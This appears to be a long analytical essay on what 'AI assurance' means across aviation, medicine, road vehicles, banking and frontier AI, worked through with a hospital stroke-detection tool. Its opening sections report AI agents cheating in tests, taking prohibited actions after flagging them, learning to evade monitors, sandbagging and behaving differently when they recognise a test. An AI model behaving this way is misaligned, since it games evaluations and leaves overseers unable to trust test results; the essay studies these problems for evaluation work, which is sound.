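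The result is much weaker evidence about new kinds of work. Suppose Gray Swan ran each scenario 40 times, and all eight cases of cheating came from one scenario. The model would then have cheated 20% of the time in that scenario and never in the other 24, and a company whose work resembled that scenario should expect a rate nearer 20%. More runs of the same 25 scenarios would not solve this problem. Even if the model had cheated in none of them, the zero-failure formula with *n* = 25 would give an upper bound of 11% on the share of scenarios in which it cheats, and that bound assumes Gray Swan drew its scenarios at random from real work.

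A cheating rate depends on the tasks and instructions as well as the model. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 11% of cases on CheatBench, a benchmark developed by the non-profit Center for AI Safety. The model's rate in Gray Swan's test was 4.1%. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's developers, told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control the problem.

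The 0.8% rate covers only scenarios that give the agent an opportunity to cheat. Many ordinary tasks may offer none, so the figure isn't the share of all the model's work in which it cheats. But TechRadar quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents meet such opportunities "many times a day". With 100 independent opportunities at 0.8% each, the chance of at least one instance of cheating is 55%.

The true rate may also be higher than the measured one. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used a language model to look for cheating in other models' reasoning and actions during its tests. It treats the results as lower bounds because this monitor may miss cases. A rate also doesn't measure how serious the cheating is. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that more capable models could do more harm even if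 they cheat no more often.

### Models that recognise a test

Another problem arises if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Mazeika told IT Brew that models "are aware that they're being monitored" and that training can inadvertently teach them to evade the monitors, because this is the most efficient way to earn a reward. He said this problem was mainly theoretical until recently. His remark is an expert's account of monitoring during training, so it is only indirect evidence that models can recognise a test.

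In AISI's cybersecurity tests, according to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. Noticing the rules did not make either model follow them, but a model that can identify the rules of a test may also be able to tell that it is being tested.

A model might recognise 96% of tests and never cheat when it does, but cheat in 20% of its other runs. Its measured cheating rate would be 0.8%, but its rate in ordinary work would be 20% if it never mistook that work for a test. Three million test runs would only measure the 0.8% more precisely. The bounds calculated earlier do not apply to ordinary work because the trials come from a different population, occasions when the model may think someone is checking.

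The error could also go the other way. A model that learned in training to exploit artificial tasks might cheat more in a test than in real use. An assessor therefore can't correct for the problem simply by adding a safety margin.

Assessors can make tests more like real work, or compare test results with records from actual use. Under *Frontier AI Auditing*, auditors at AAL-2 would also examine a model's internals for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in a test). This is probably less of a risk with the stroke tool, because it processes one scan at a time and is unlikely to have been rewarded for evading anyone. The hospital can still check by running the tool on current patients' scans with its flags hidden from doctors, which it might do anyway before buying.

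### Looking for doubts or calculating confidence

Because tests leave so much open, confidence also depends on the argument that connects the tests to the claim. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed a way to judge such arguments in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) and developed it in their 2024 paper. They want each step to be deductive, so that if the supporting claims are true, the conclusion must be true. Any condition that a step depends on must be stated as a separate claim. For example, an argument that divides the hospital's patients into men and women over 18 needs a claim that the hospital never scans children.

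Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are doubts that could overturn a claim, such as "the vendor used some of the test scans in training". Until this doubt is resolved, the claim about the miss rate counts as unsupported, though not as false. If the doubt proves correct, the vendor has to change its argument and probably repeat the test. If it proves mistaken, the reviewers record why, so that later reviewers don't have to investigate it again. The argument is good enough when the reviewers are confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision. They may accept small doubts, but these can add up. Ten unresolved warnings from a code-checking program might be acceptable when 100 would not be.

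Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend asking how well the evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. A tool that misses 5% of strokes in the long run has about an 11% chance of missing exactly seven in a test of 100 strokes, and a tool that misses 10% has about a 9% chance. The vendor's result of seven misses is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely from the better tool, so it hardly helps the hospital tell which one it is buying. Two misses would have been about 50 times as likely from the better tool.

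This method encourages people to look for reasons they might be wrong, but they can answer only the doubts that occur to them. It also requires near-complete understanding of how a system works. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote their 2024 paper mainly for conventional systems such as flight controls, and deal with AI elsewhere. Reviewers of a learned model may never be able to remove the doubt that "we don't know why it works".

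Other researchers have tried to calculate confidence in a whole argument from confidence in its parts. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 such techniques for NASA and found examples in which nine gave implausible results. The other three were not tested this way because their published examples were missing or unsuitable for building a counterexample.

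One counterexample concerns an argument that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list, which depends on the list being complete. The original example assumed 85% confidence in the list and calculated 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway reduced confidence in the list to 0.01%, the technique still gave 86.4% confidence in safety. Other techniques average confidence over the parts of an argument, so splitting a strong part into several smaller ones can raise overall confidence without any new evidence.

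Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence for the techniques. In one experiment, 31 master's students judged sample arguments, and the technique's results differed from their judgements by roughly one category on a five-point scale. The students' own repeated judgements varied by about as much. The experimenters may have used the same data to set the technique's parameters and to test it, and agreement with students wouldn't show that the students were right. Graydon and Holloway found no comparison of calculated confidence with how often claims turned out to be true.

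Barrett and colleagues tried two formulas from Assurance 2.0 on part of an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of helping with cyberattacks. That part had seven components, and 95% confidence overall required 99.3% confidence in each, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. They doubted that anyone could reach such confidence in judgements about the future, and they expected a full argument to be even harder.

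Barrett and colleagues recognised that some of that difficulty comes from the formulas, and suggested that other argument structures might do better. Multiplication lowers the total with every added component, even when it is a second, independent check that should raise confidence. In August 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending either formula for general use. Their *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) offers a replacement that depends on how the components support the conclusion. For example, two different checks for the same fault can increase confidence, while claims about separate parts of a system can contribute in proportion to their importance.

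They also reply to Graydon and Holloway. Reviewers using their method first reject any argument with an unsound step, and calculate confidence only for those that remain. If they had only 0.01% confidence that the hazard list was complete, they would reject the argument at the first stage. With 85% confidence in the list, the new method gives 76.5% confidence in safety, and with 99.9% it gives 89.9%.

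These figures are more plausible, but the reply relies on reviewers to reject bad arguments, and nobody knows how often they miss them. The inputs are still people's estimates. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a number can mislead, and cite the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose managers relied on risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about its seals in cold weather. They add that words can mislead too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood "fair chance" differently.

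Bloomfield and Rushby now treat the calculation as secondary to the search for doubts, and recommend it mainly for comparing arguments and deciding where more work would help. That seems right. The hospital can use a low figure for one step to decide where to ask for more evidence, whereas accepting any tool that scores 95% would give the vendor a reason to adjust its estimates.

Even a rough estimate can correct an exaggerated claim. Suppose an argument concludes that the chance of a serious failure is one in a million, and reviewers are 95% confident in the argument. If the argument is wrong, they think the chance could be one in 100. The overall chance is then about one in 2,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Another million clean trials would barely change this figure unless they reduced the doubt about the argument.

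### When assurance lapses

Reasons for confidence can also stop applying when the system changes. The clearest case is a new version of the model, but a system can change while its model stays the same, which *Frontier AI Auditing* calls configuration drift. A developer might change the system's instructions, connect it to a new tool, relax a filter or send some users' requests to a different model. A new threshold would be enough to change the stroke tool in this way.

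The data can change as well. A scanner's sensor may deteriorate, or a nearby hospital may close and send its older patients here. The hospital might also use the tool in a new way, such as relying on its flags to decide which scans the radiologist can leave unread. The earlier evidence about overlooked strokes would then no longer apply, and the vendor might not hear of the change.

An incident can cast doubt on a claim even if the error rate is consistent with the one the hospital accepted. Suppose the tool attaches a flag to the wrong patient once in 50,000 scans, and the investigation reveals a cause that nobody had considered, such as two patients with the same name and date of birth. The hospital should treat this as a defeater and suspend its reliance on the claim until someone has found out how often the cause occurs.

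A fixed expiry date is the simplest way to deal with these changes. It needs no monitoring equipment, and it forces a review even if nobody has noticed a problem. But if a certificate lasts a year and the vendor updates the tool in the second month, the certificate describes an old version for ten months. If nothing changes during the year, the hospital pays for an unnecessary test.

The alternative is to renew assurance after particular events, such as an update, a new use or an incident. This directs effort to known changes, but slow drift in the data may produce no event, and someone has to decide which changes are large enough to require renewal. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that there is no consensus on this for AI. A company that updated its system every month and commissioned an AAL-1 audit each time would spend between $3.6 million and $7.2 million a year at the paper's estimated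 prices, while one that treated every update as minor might never commission another audit.

Continuous monitoring can detect changes that nobody announced. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends it for the things that change fastest, such as a system's behaviour and settings, along with reviews after events such as training runs and releases. It suggests a thorough assessment once or twice a year for things that change more slowly, such as a company's management and safety culture. It also proposes live certification, in which each certificate lists the conditions it depends on. After a material change, the certifier flags or downgrades the certificate until someone has reviewed the change. Kapusta and colleagues similarly make a declaration of assurance depend on continued upkeep.

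When failures are rare, even continuous monitoring can be slow to detect a change. The hospital sees about 42 strokes a month. If the tool misses 7% of them, it will miss about three in a typical month. If its miss rate doubles to 14%, it will miss about six. An alarm set at six misses a month would go off by chance in about one normal month in 14, and would catch the doubled rate in only a little over half of the affected months. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but take longer to detect the change.

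Combining all three makes sense for the stroke tool. The hospital could retest after each update that affects the model or its threshold, count misses every month, and let the assurance expire after a year whatever the counts show. The monthly count works only while a radiologist reads every scan. If the hospital begins to leave unflagged scans unread, it won't be able to tell whether the tool is missing more strokes.

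## How and why the meaning changes from field to field

Each field had its own way of justifying confidence long before it used AI. The hospital can retest the stroke tool after each update and count its misses every month because it can tolerate discovering a mistake after it happens. A bank can too, and it routinely learns from bad loans, but an airline can't wait for a crash to learn that its software is faulty.

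### Aviation: finding the errors in learning

In a March 2024 concept paper, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, defined "learning assurance" as the "planned and systematic actions used to substantiate, at an adequate level of confidence", that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The learned component must then meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise (perform well on data not used in training), and cope with adverse conditions.

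Most of this wording predates its use for AI. ARP4754A, an industry guideline for aircraft systems, defines "development assurance" in nearly the same terms, except that it refers to errors in requirements, design and implementation. Engineers who follow it trace each part of a system back to a requirement. They can't do this for behaviour that comes from training, so EASA directs them to examine the data and the training instead. The concern is still that an unnoticed development mistake will bring down an aircraft. The manufacturer supplies the evidence, and the regulator decides whether to accept it.

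EASA uses "AI assurance" more broadly than "learning assurance". AI assurance also covers explanations for developers and accident investigators, and the recording of data in service. But it is only one of four parts of EASA's trustworthiness framework, so a system could pass it and fail on human factors, for example. The British government uses the same phrase for measuring trustworthiness as a whole. EASA also uses "assurance" for both the work and its result. Learning assurance is a set of actions, but in a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) describes AI assurance as "evidence" that a system performs its function safely and reliably.

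The data requirements start from the component's operational design domain, EASA's term for its operating envelope. For a camera that finds runways, a developer might divide distance into 10 bands, angle into 8, light into 4 and weather into 5, which makes 1,600 combinations. The developer can then check that the data are complete by counting the images in each combination. A collection of 100,000 images averages about 62 per combination, but may have none for a steep approach in snow with a low sun.

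Data can be complete without being representative. If the developer collects equal numbers of images for all five kinds of weather, including fog, then 20% of the images show fog, though perhaps only 2% of real landings take place in it. The images are useful for finding weaknesses, but the system's overall error rate on them would be a poor estimate of its error rate in service. EASA accepts that judging completeness takes extensive expert work and must be done case by case.

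EASA requires separate datasets for training the model, comparing versions and testing the result. In safety-related applications, the test set may not share any data points with the other two. If the developer changes the training to fix a weakness found in the test, that test set may no longer be independent and the developer may need a new one. This would be expensive for the stroke tool's vendor, since each failed test could use up another 500 scans.

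For training, developers must record the model's design, the learning method and its settings, and the performance they expect. They must show that they can reproduce the result, and must examine what happens if they change some training data or start from different initial values. They then test the trained model with sensor noise, at the edges of its domain, outside the domain, and on inputs chosen to make it fail. EASA's 2024 paper rules out systems that keep learning in service.

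Generalisation is the hardest demand. Let *E*ᵢₙ be the model's error rate in training and *E*ₒᵤₜ its expected error rate in operation. The generalisation gap *G* is the absolute difference between them. EASA asks for a bound of the form P(*G* < *ε*) > 1 − *δ*, where *ε* is the largest tolerable gap and *δ* is the tolerable chance that the bound fails. Its paper gives one from statistical learning theory:

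*G* < √([*d* ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*)] / *N*)

Here *N* is the number of training examples, and *d* measures the complexity of the set of patterns the family of models can fit. With *d* = 10,000, a million examples and *δ* = 0.05, the bound is about 0.23. The bound therefore allows a model with a 1% error rate in training to have a rate of about 24% in operation. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take about 1.2 billion examples. EASA concedes that for large neural networks such bounds are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of data.

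Developers can instead calculate a bound from a large separate test, however complex the model is. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, 100,000 independent test images put the true error rate within about 0.43 percentage points of the measured one, with 95% confidence. The bound holds only if the test images come from the same population as those captured in flight. Even then, 0.43 points is a huge margin for a function whose failure could kill everyone on board.

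EASA therefore limits where manufacturers can use learned components. Under the 2024 paper, it will at first refuse them at the two highest levels of criticality. EASA will accept components that learned from unlabelled data only at a low level of criticality.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) shows what stronger evidence could look like. It considers a collision-avoidance system that looks up its advice to the pilot in a large table. A neural network can reproduce the table in much less memory but gets some entries wrong. Christensen and colleagues check every entry and store the correct advice for the ones the network gets wrong in a small second table, which overrides the network. The combined system therefore gives the correct advice for every entry in the original table. Their best networks got at least 97% of the entries right, and the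 combined system for horizontal manoeuvres was almost 1,000 times smaller than the original table.

This comes close to proof, but only because a table of right answers already existed. Nobody has such a table for brain scans. The check also covers only the points on the grid, and only for simplified systems. The tables for the full systems are up to 10,000 times larger.

None of EASA's guidance on learning assurance is final. In November 2025 the agency proposed specifications, which it describes as a response to the European Union's AI Act, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which adds more autonomous systems and further AI techniques. The consultation closed on 12 August. Industry and regulators are also writing a joint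 standard, ED-324/ARP6983. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), regulators are likely to recognise it as a way of complying, but Christensen and colleagues described it as forthcoming in August 2026.

### Medicine: the laboratories that nobody built

American medical law used "assurance" in its own sense before AI. The makers of the riskiest devices must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness. Under the regulations, a device is safe in this sense if its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks. An accountant who gives "reasonable assurance" means instead that there is a low risk that the accountant's own conclusion is wrong.

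A hospital can't tell from FDA approval how a tool will perform on its own patients. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024), published in the medical journal *JAMA*, proposed laboratories to help fill this gap by providing assurance that "the use of AI is fair, appropriate, valid, effective, and safe". They would test models and share reports on how each performed over time, at different sites and on different populations. The aim was to guard against models that work where they were developed but do badly elsewhere.

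Leaders of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit whose members include hospitals and technology companies, proposed about 30 laboratories, spread across the country to reflect its population. CHAI based its draft scheme for certifying them on ISO 17025, the usual standard for testing laboratories, and required them to disclose conflicts of interest. CHAI said the laboratories had no part in government regulation. Each hospital would have read a laboratory's report and decided for itself.

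According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*, Republican members of Congress objected in June 2024, warning the FDA against outsourcing its work to a body that did not guarantee small businesses a voice. The venture capital firm a16z argued that large companies such as Google and Microsoft could use CHAI to control which start-ups reached the market. Developers had reason to worry about their intellectual property if the laboratories were at academic medical centres. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI members hash out remaining questions about AI assurance labs* reports that in October 2024 about 80 people from CHAI's member organisations were still asking who the laboratories' main customers would be and who would pay.

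Mayo Clinic Platform's *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?* raised a problem that better governance would not have solved. A national network that ignores local needs and ways of working will probably approve tools that fall short in practice. But if every hospital runs its own laboratory, small hospitals are at a disadvantage, and laboratories run by large AI developers have an obvious conflict of interest. CHAI's first certified partnership used data from two medical schools to test models for heart failure. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms*, it could test a model on nationally representative data but couldn't validate it locally. The stroke tool might miss 7% of strokes in a test on national data and 14% on the hospital's night shift.

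By then CHAI had changed course. Its chief executive, Brian Anderson, told Fierce Healthcare that the idea of the laboratories had been a misstep and collapsed near the start of President Trump's second term. CHAI had assumed that doctors and nurses would care most about checks before purchase, but they cared more about monitoring afterwards. One of the country's best-resourced hospitals was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models.

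For a while after the plan ended, CHAI kept the word "assurance" and called the companies it recommended "assurance resource providers", although most of them sold software for managing AI inside a hospital rather than independent tests. In February 2026 it told the companies to stop describing themselves as certified by CHAI.

The government had turned against CHAI in the meantime. Jim O'Neill, then deputy health secretary, called it a potential "cartel" that could pressure start-ups to join, according to Becker's Hospital Review (*Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*). His objection to CHAI's market power would have applied even if the tests had been excellent. The local problem is more serious for a hospital. As 2026 approached, Fierce Healthcare reported that the national network was no longer planned and that several rival certification schemes had taken its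 place. The American Heart Association is working on a smaller laboratory for models that predict heart disease and related conditions.

### Road vehicles: harm when nothing is broken

Car engineers separate two causes of accidents. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but aren't good enough, such as a camera that fails to recognise a pedestrian behind a large umbrella. The distinction is less clear for learned models, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a gap in the training data is a fault or a limitation. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals with AI errors from either cause.

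It calls for an assurance argument that the AI does not create unreasonable risk in the vehicle. The argument connects this claim to the safety requirements, the data, the design, the test results and the plans for monitoring cars on the road. UL 4600, an American standard, similarly requires a safety case for a whole autonomous vehicle, but doesn't set a minimum level of performance.

The argument can matter more than the test score. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 5% of video frames, and the car fails to brake only after three misses in a row. If the misses are independent, three in a row happen once in 8,000 sequences. But if an umbrella caused the first miss, it will probably cause the next two as well. An engineer who multiplies the three probabilities needs evidence that the misses are independent, and testing another million ordinary frames may not provide it.

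Much of the acceptance happens inside the industry. For the most dangerous functions, ISO 26262 requires an assessor whose management, resources and release authority are independent of the development department, but who can work for the same company. In Europe a public authority must also approve each type of vehicle before sale, whereas American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards. ISO/PAS 8800 is voluntary unless a customer or regulator demands it. ISO issued it as a provisional document, due for review after three years.

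### Banking: an expert with the power to object

American banks have long managed "model risk", and their nearest equivalent to assurance is validation. They followed SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve issued in 2011. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

Under the new guidance, validation means evaluating whether a model performs as expected, how reliable it is, and what its limitations are. This is broader than NIST's use of the word, which concerns users' needs. Validators examine the model's design and assumptions, compare its outputs with what happened, and keep monitoring it. Suppose a model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers will default within a year, and 3% do. If borrowers default independently, 300 defaults would almost never happen by chance when 200 were expected. In a recession,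 though, borrowers default together, so the validators have to work out whether the model was wrong or the economy changed.

Banks also need "effective challenge", critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. These experts must be able to find faults, independent enough to stay objective, and influential enough in the bank for others to act on their objections. Definitions of assurance in other fields often require competence and independence, but seldom influence. A validator has not provided effective challenge if they correctly report that a model is failing but the trading desk ignores them.

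Regulators now define model risk more narrowly. SR 11-7 defined it by "adverse consequences", including damage to a bank's reputation, while the new definition refers to adverse *financial* consequences. A lending model that rejects creditworthy applicants from one neighbourhood may cost the bank little. Other laws deal with discrimination, but a validator who follows the new definition closely could overlook such discrimination.

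The bank itself accepts the evidence, and supervisors look at how it manages its models. They will not criticise a bank just for departing from the guidance, but they may still act against unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The guidance also allows a bank with an urgent need to use a model before validating it, with limits on its use or closer monitoring, which an aircraft manufacturer could not expect. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management*, the agencies plan to request information about AI models, including both of these.

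### Frontier AI: from controlling a system to arguing about it

In 2018, researchers at DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, divided AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Specification means making sure a system's objective is what its designers really want. Robustness means the system keeps working safely under unexpected conditions or attack. Assurance means people can understand what a running system is doing and correct it, for example by inspecting its internal workings or interrupting it.

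In this sense, assurance is people's ability to control a system. A reliable off switch contributes to it even if nobody has shown that the system is safe, whereas under ISO's definition the switch would count only as part of the grounds for a claim. The two definitions are related, since evidence that the switch works could support a claim that operators can prevent harm. But a company could have an excellent argument that a system is safe and no way to stop the system if the argument turned out to be wrong.

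Later surveys of alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, used "assurance" in a sense closer to its use in engineering. *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), by Ji, Qiu and colleagues, separates training an aligned system from checking and governing it afterwards. It places assurance in the second group, together with safety tests, methods for interpreting a model and checks against human values. The emphasis has shifted from correcting a system in operation towards finding out whether its training succeeded.

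A frontier safety case goes further by making the argument explicit. Developers can argue that a model is unable to cause a particular catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it would not try. The first argument is the easiest to test, but it stops holding as models improve. The second needs evidence from people who attack the safeguards. The third is the hardest to support if the model can recognise when it is being tested.

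Google DeepMind already required safety case reviews before releasing models with certain dangerous capabilities, and in September 2025 it extended them to some large-scale uses inside the company. A month later Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that one of its models would sabotage people's work. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report. In February 2026 Anthropic made risk reports a regular part of its safety policy.

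These documents resemble the safety cases of older industries, but the developer usually still writes the argument, sets the acceptable risk and decides whether to go ahead. No common standard determines what a frontier safety case must contain. The Illinois audits will check whether developers follow their own frameworks, and the assurance levels proposed for frontier audits describe how sure an outsider can be. Neither gives a regulator EASA's role of accepting or rejecting the case before use.

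### What managers call it

The British government, which prefers the term "AI assurance", commissioned a study of whether businesses understand it. *AI Assurance Taxonomies* (Houghton and King, 2024), written for the consultancy DG Cities, reports the results of a survey of 1,347 business leaders and managers in seven industries, and of 30 interviews with people who develop or use AI in recruitment and human resources, finance, and connected or self-driving vehicles.

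Thirty percent of the managers surveyed preferred the term "AI governance" for the processes that make sure AI works and is used as intended, while 20% preferred "AI quality assurance", 13% "AI risk management" and 10% "AI assurance". The two terms containing "assurance" together matched "AI governance". Actual use differed by industry. In manufacturing, 21% used "AI assurance", compared with 10% in financial services, where 30% used "AI risk management". If each industry supplied about 190 respondents, chance alone would rarely produce such a wide gap in the use of "AI assurance".

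The interviews help explain the figures. Vehicle companies mostly named safety as the main risk, while finance and recruitment firms worried about bias and fairness in decisions about bank customers or job applicants. A manager at a bank said that "AI risk management" felt right because risk management was already a big part of banking, but that "AI assurance" was "too woolly". A developer in the vehicle industry complained that "AI assurance" leaves open what someone is assuring and how much evidence is enough.

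The survey measured which words people prefer, which is weak evidence of what they do. Two managers could choose "governance" and mean different things by it. Only half of the respondents said that "audit", "assessment" and "assurance" had different meanings. The finance interviews also show that people in the same field can worry about different harms. American bank regulators and British finance managers both work on banking, but each group named the harm it would have to answer for. The regulators define model risk by its financial consequences, while the managers spoke about fairness to customers.

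### How much comes from risk and how much from habit

| Field | Failure it fears | When mistakes show | Who accepts the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | An unnoticed error causes a crash | Perhaps never in testing | A regulator, before use |
| Medicine | A tool that worked elsewhere fails on local patients | Within months, if someone checks every case | The FDA for the device, the hospital for its own use |
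| Road vehicles | A car causes harm, even with nothing broken | Perhaps after millions of kilometres | The manufacturer's assessors, and in Europe a public authority |
| Banking | Bad estimates lose money | As borrowers repay or default | The bank, under supervision |
| Frontier AI | A model causes or assists a catastrophe | Perhaps only once the harm has happened | Mostly the developer |

What counts as evidence differs between fields largely because the risks differ. A bank can compare thousands of predictions with what actually happened and survive the wrong ones, so it can rely heavily on outcomes. Aircraft manufacturers have to find errors before anyone flies, so they need detailed records of how they built the system.

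Comparisons within a field are better evidence of how risk changes the meaning of assurance than comparisons between fields, because the profession and its vocabulary stay the same. EASA would allow some overlap between training and test data in low-criticality applications, but not in high-criticality ones. Banks may do little more than identify and monitor a model that hardly affects their business. *A Structured Comparison of the Coalition for Health AI Responsible AI Guide* makes a similar point about medicine, where a language model may give persuasive wrong answers and needs different checks from a tool that classifies images.

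Risk explains less well why fields use different words and different forms of evidence. Aircraft and car manufacturers both fear that a design error will kill people, but aviation engineers mainly show that they have met a list of objectives, while car engineers write an argument. EASA's definition of learning assurance follows an older definition almost phrase by phrase. Finance and recruitment firms named the same risk, unfairness, but preferred different terms for different reasons. The recruiters associated "trustworthy AI" with transparency and equality. Several people in finance recalled their sector's move to "responsible banking" after the 2008 crash and considered "responsible AI" the more objective term.

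That last example also shows why habit and risk are hard to separate, since a professional habit may have begun as a response to an earlier disaster. Bank regulators want validators to have influence, presumably because they have seen banks ignore good advice. Such a habit can be worth borrowing in other fields. A hospital would benefit from a radiologist with enough influence to get the stroke tool switched off.

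Neither explanation accounts for who accepts the evidence. In early 2024, CHAI's leaders proposed laboratories to check AI tools before purchase. By early 2025, patients faced much the same risks from AI, but after talking to hospitals CHAI had dropped the plan and turned to governing tools already in use. Law also matters. A car's software can be equally dangerous in Germany and Texas, but only Germany requires a public authority to approve the vehicle before sale.

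Risk therefore seems to mostly determine how much evidence a field demands and when, while habit mostly determines what people call that evidence and how they present it, though nobody has measured the proportions. A company that moves from fraud detection into stroke software may honestly describe its tool as "validated", meaning that its own experts challenged the model and will compare its outputs with events after launch. Those events can include stolen payments that a bank can refund when the tool is a fraud model, but missed strokes when it is the stroke tool. The hospital should therefore ask how much of the comparison the company made before launch, and on whose scans.

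## Writing a working definition and trying it on a case

A hospital that has to ask every vendor these questions would benefit from writing down once what it will accept as assurance. The working definition below is for a buyer deciding whether to rely on a system that someone else built. A regulator or a bank might need a different definition.

> Assurance is the evidence and answered doubts that justify a relying party's confidence in a claim about one version of a system in a stated context of use. A named assessor has examined both, with stated access and to a stated level of scrutiny. The justification holds until a stated date.

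Almost all of this working definition comes from published ones. The "grounds" and the justified confidence come from ISO/IEC/IEEE, and so do several other parts, which are in its definition of a claim. It defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that limits the value of a clearly defined property and the uncertainty about that value, for a stated time and under stated conditions. A vendor who wrote such a claim would have stated the level, the expiry and much of the context of use. The relying party and the named assessor come from the accountants, and the rule that assurance depends on the system staying within its scope comes from Kapusta and colleagues.

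The part of the definition about answered doubts comes from the search for defeaters in *Assurance 2.0*. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a written record for each doubt, giving the reasons for raising or dismissing it, how much it could weaken the argument, and the assumptions behind that judgement. It also warns that some doubts can inflate confidence. For example, a vendor could appear thorough by listing and answering 50 trivial doubts.

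For the stroke tool, the hospital might fill in the definition like this.

| Slot | Entry for the stroke tool |
|---|---|
| System and version | Version 4.1, with its flagging threshold at 0.6 |
| Context of use | Adults at this hospital, with the scanner's present software and a radiologist who reads every scan |
| Claim | The tool flags at least 90% of strokes |
| Relying party | The hospital's medical director |
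| Assessor and access | A university laboratory that the hospital chose, which can run the tool and see the vendor's training records |
| Evidence | The tool's results on 200 confirmed strokes from this hospital |
| Answered doubts | "The vendor trained the tool on some of these scans": the laboratory checked the records and found none |
| Level | The lower 95% confidence bound must be at least 90%, by a formula agreed before the test |
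| Expiry | After 12 months, or at any change to the tool, the scanner or the scanner's software |

A tool that flagged every scan would satisfy this claim, so the hospital also needs a limit on false alarms. ISO/IEC/IEEE allow a claim to combine several others, and the limit could be one of them.

A vendor could still fill all nine slots badly, but a weak entry will be visible to the buyer. If the assessor is listed as "the vendor's sales engineers", for example, the medical director can decide how much to trust their opinion.

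### Tests for any definition

Other people will want to write their own definitions, and a few tests will catch most bad ones before anyone puts them in a contract.

A working definition of assurance should be one that a system can fail to meet. One way to test this is to imagine a tool that misses half of all strokes and ask whether its vendor could still claim assurance. If the definition covers only the work of checking, the vendor could, as long as it did that work. Definitions that require "ensuring" have the opposite problem, because no system can meet them on a strict reading.

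Two competent assessors who apply the definition to the same evidence should usually reach the same verdict. A standards body could test this by giving both of them the evidence for 40 tools and comparing their verdicts. The raw agreement rate would overstate how well the definition works, because some agreement happens by chance. If each assessor passed 90% of the tools at random, they would still agree on 82% of them on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Assessors would probably agree less often on a criterion such as "fair to its users" than on a numerical limit.

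A definition should also make clear when assurance lapses. ISO/IEC/IEEE do this by giving the claim a duration. The eight-property definition of Batarseh and colleagues covers all stages of a system's life but gives no rule for when an old result no longer applies.

A definition also should not promise success. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) has a useful convention for this, which sorts the conditions that a guarantee depends on by what supports them: a mathematical proof, data, a decision by someone with authority, or an engineering assumption backed by reviews and tests. Engineers may call a condition "discharged" only if they have proved it, and must describe the others as "satisfied with stated evidence". The results on 200 strokes are data, so the laboratory could never call the claim about the stroke tool discharged.

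### Translating "safety" and "assurance" into Chinese

The last test is to translate the definition. Many AI systems are used in more than one country, and a definition that depends on a distinction in English may lose it in another language.

Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), points out that Chinese engineers have long used one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. In Zhao's account, safety is mainly about the harm a system could do to its surroundings, while security is about threats in the surroundings that could harm the system. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, but the usual Chinese translation is the same for both names.

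Zhao gives an example of how the shared word *anquan* could hide a danger. The developer of a self-driving car argues that it has dealt with every hazardous situation it identified. But an attacker might get past the check on software updates and install one that changes how readily the car detects objects. This security threat would defeat the safety claim. If the review papers describe it as an *anquan* problem, the reviewers may check only whether the list of hazards is complete and never ask for an analysis of possible attackers.

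Zhao wants engineers to keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao*, a word associated with guarding and protection, for security. Laws and standards would keep their names, and writers would explain the distinction when they first used it. The strongest objection is that the old usage is too entrenched to change. Zhao replies that new papers and textbooks can adopt the distinction first, and that an entrenched ambiguity does more damage because it gets into checklists and databases. Zhao offers examples but no count of the doubts that reviewers missed, and Chinese engineers can often tell from context which meaning is intended. Still, translators do lose the distinction. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a study of how the United States, the European Union and China treat AI as a security matter, translates *anquan* simply as "safety" in a table of Chinese terms.

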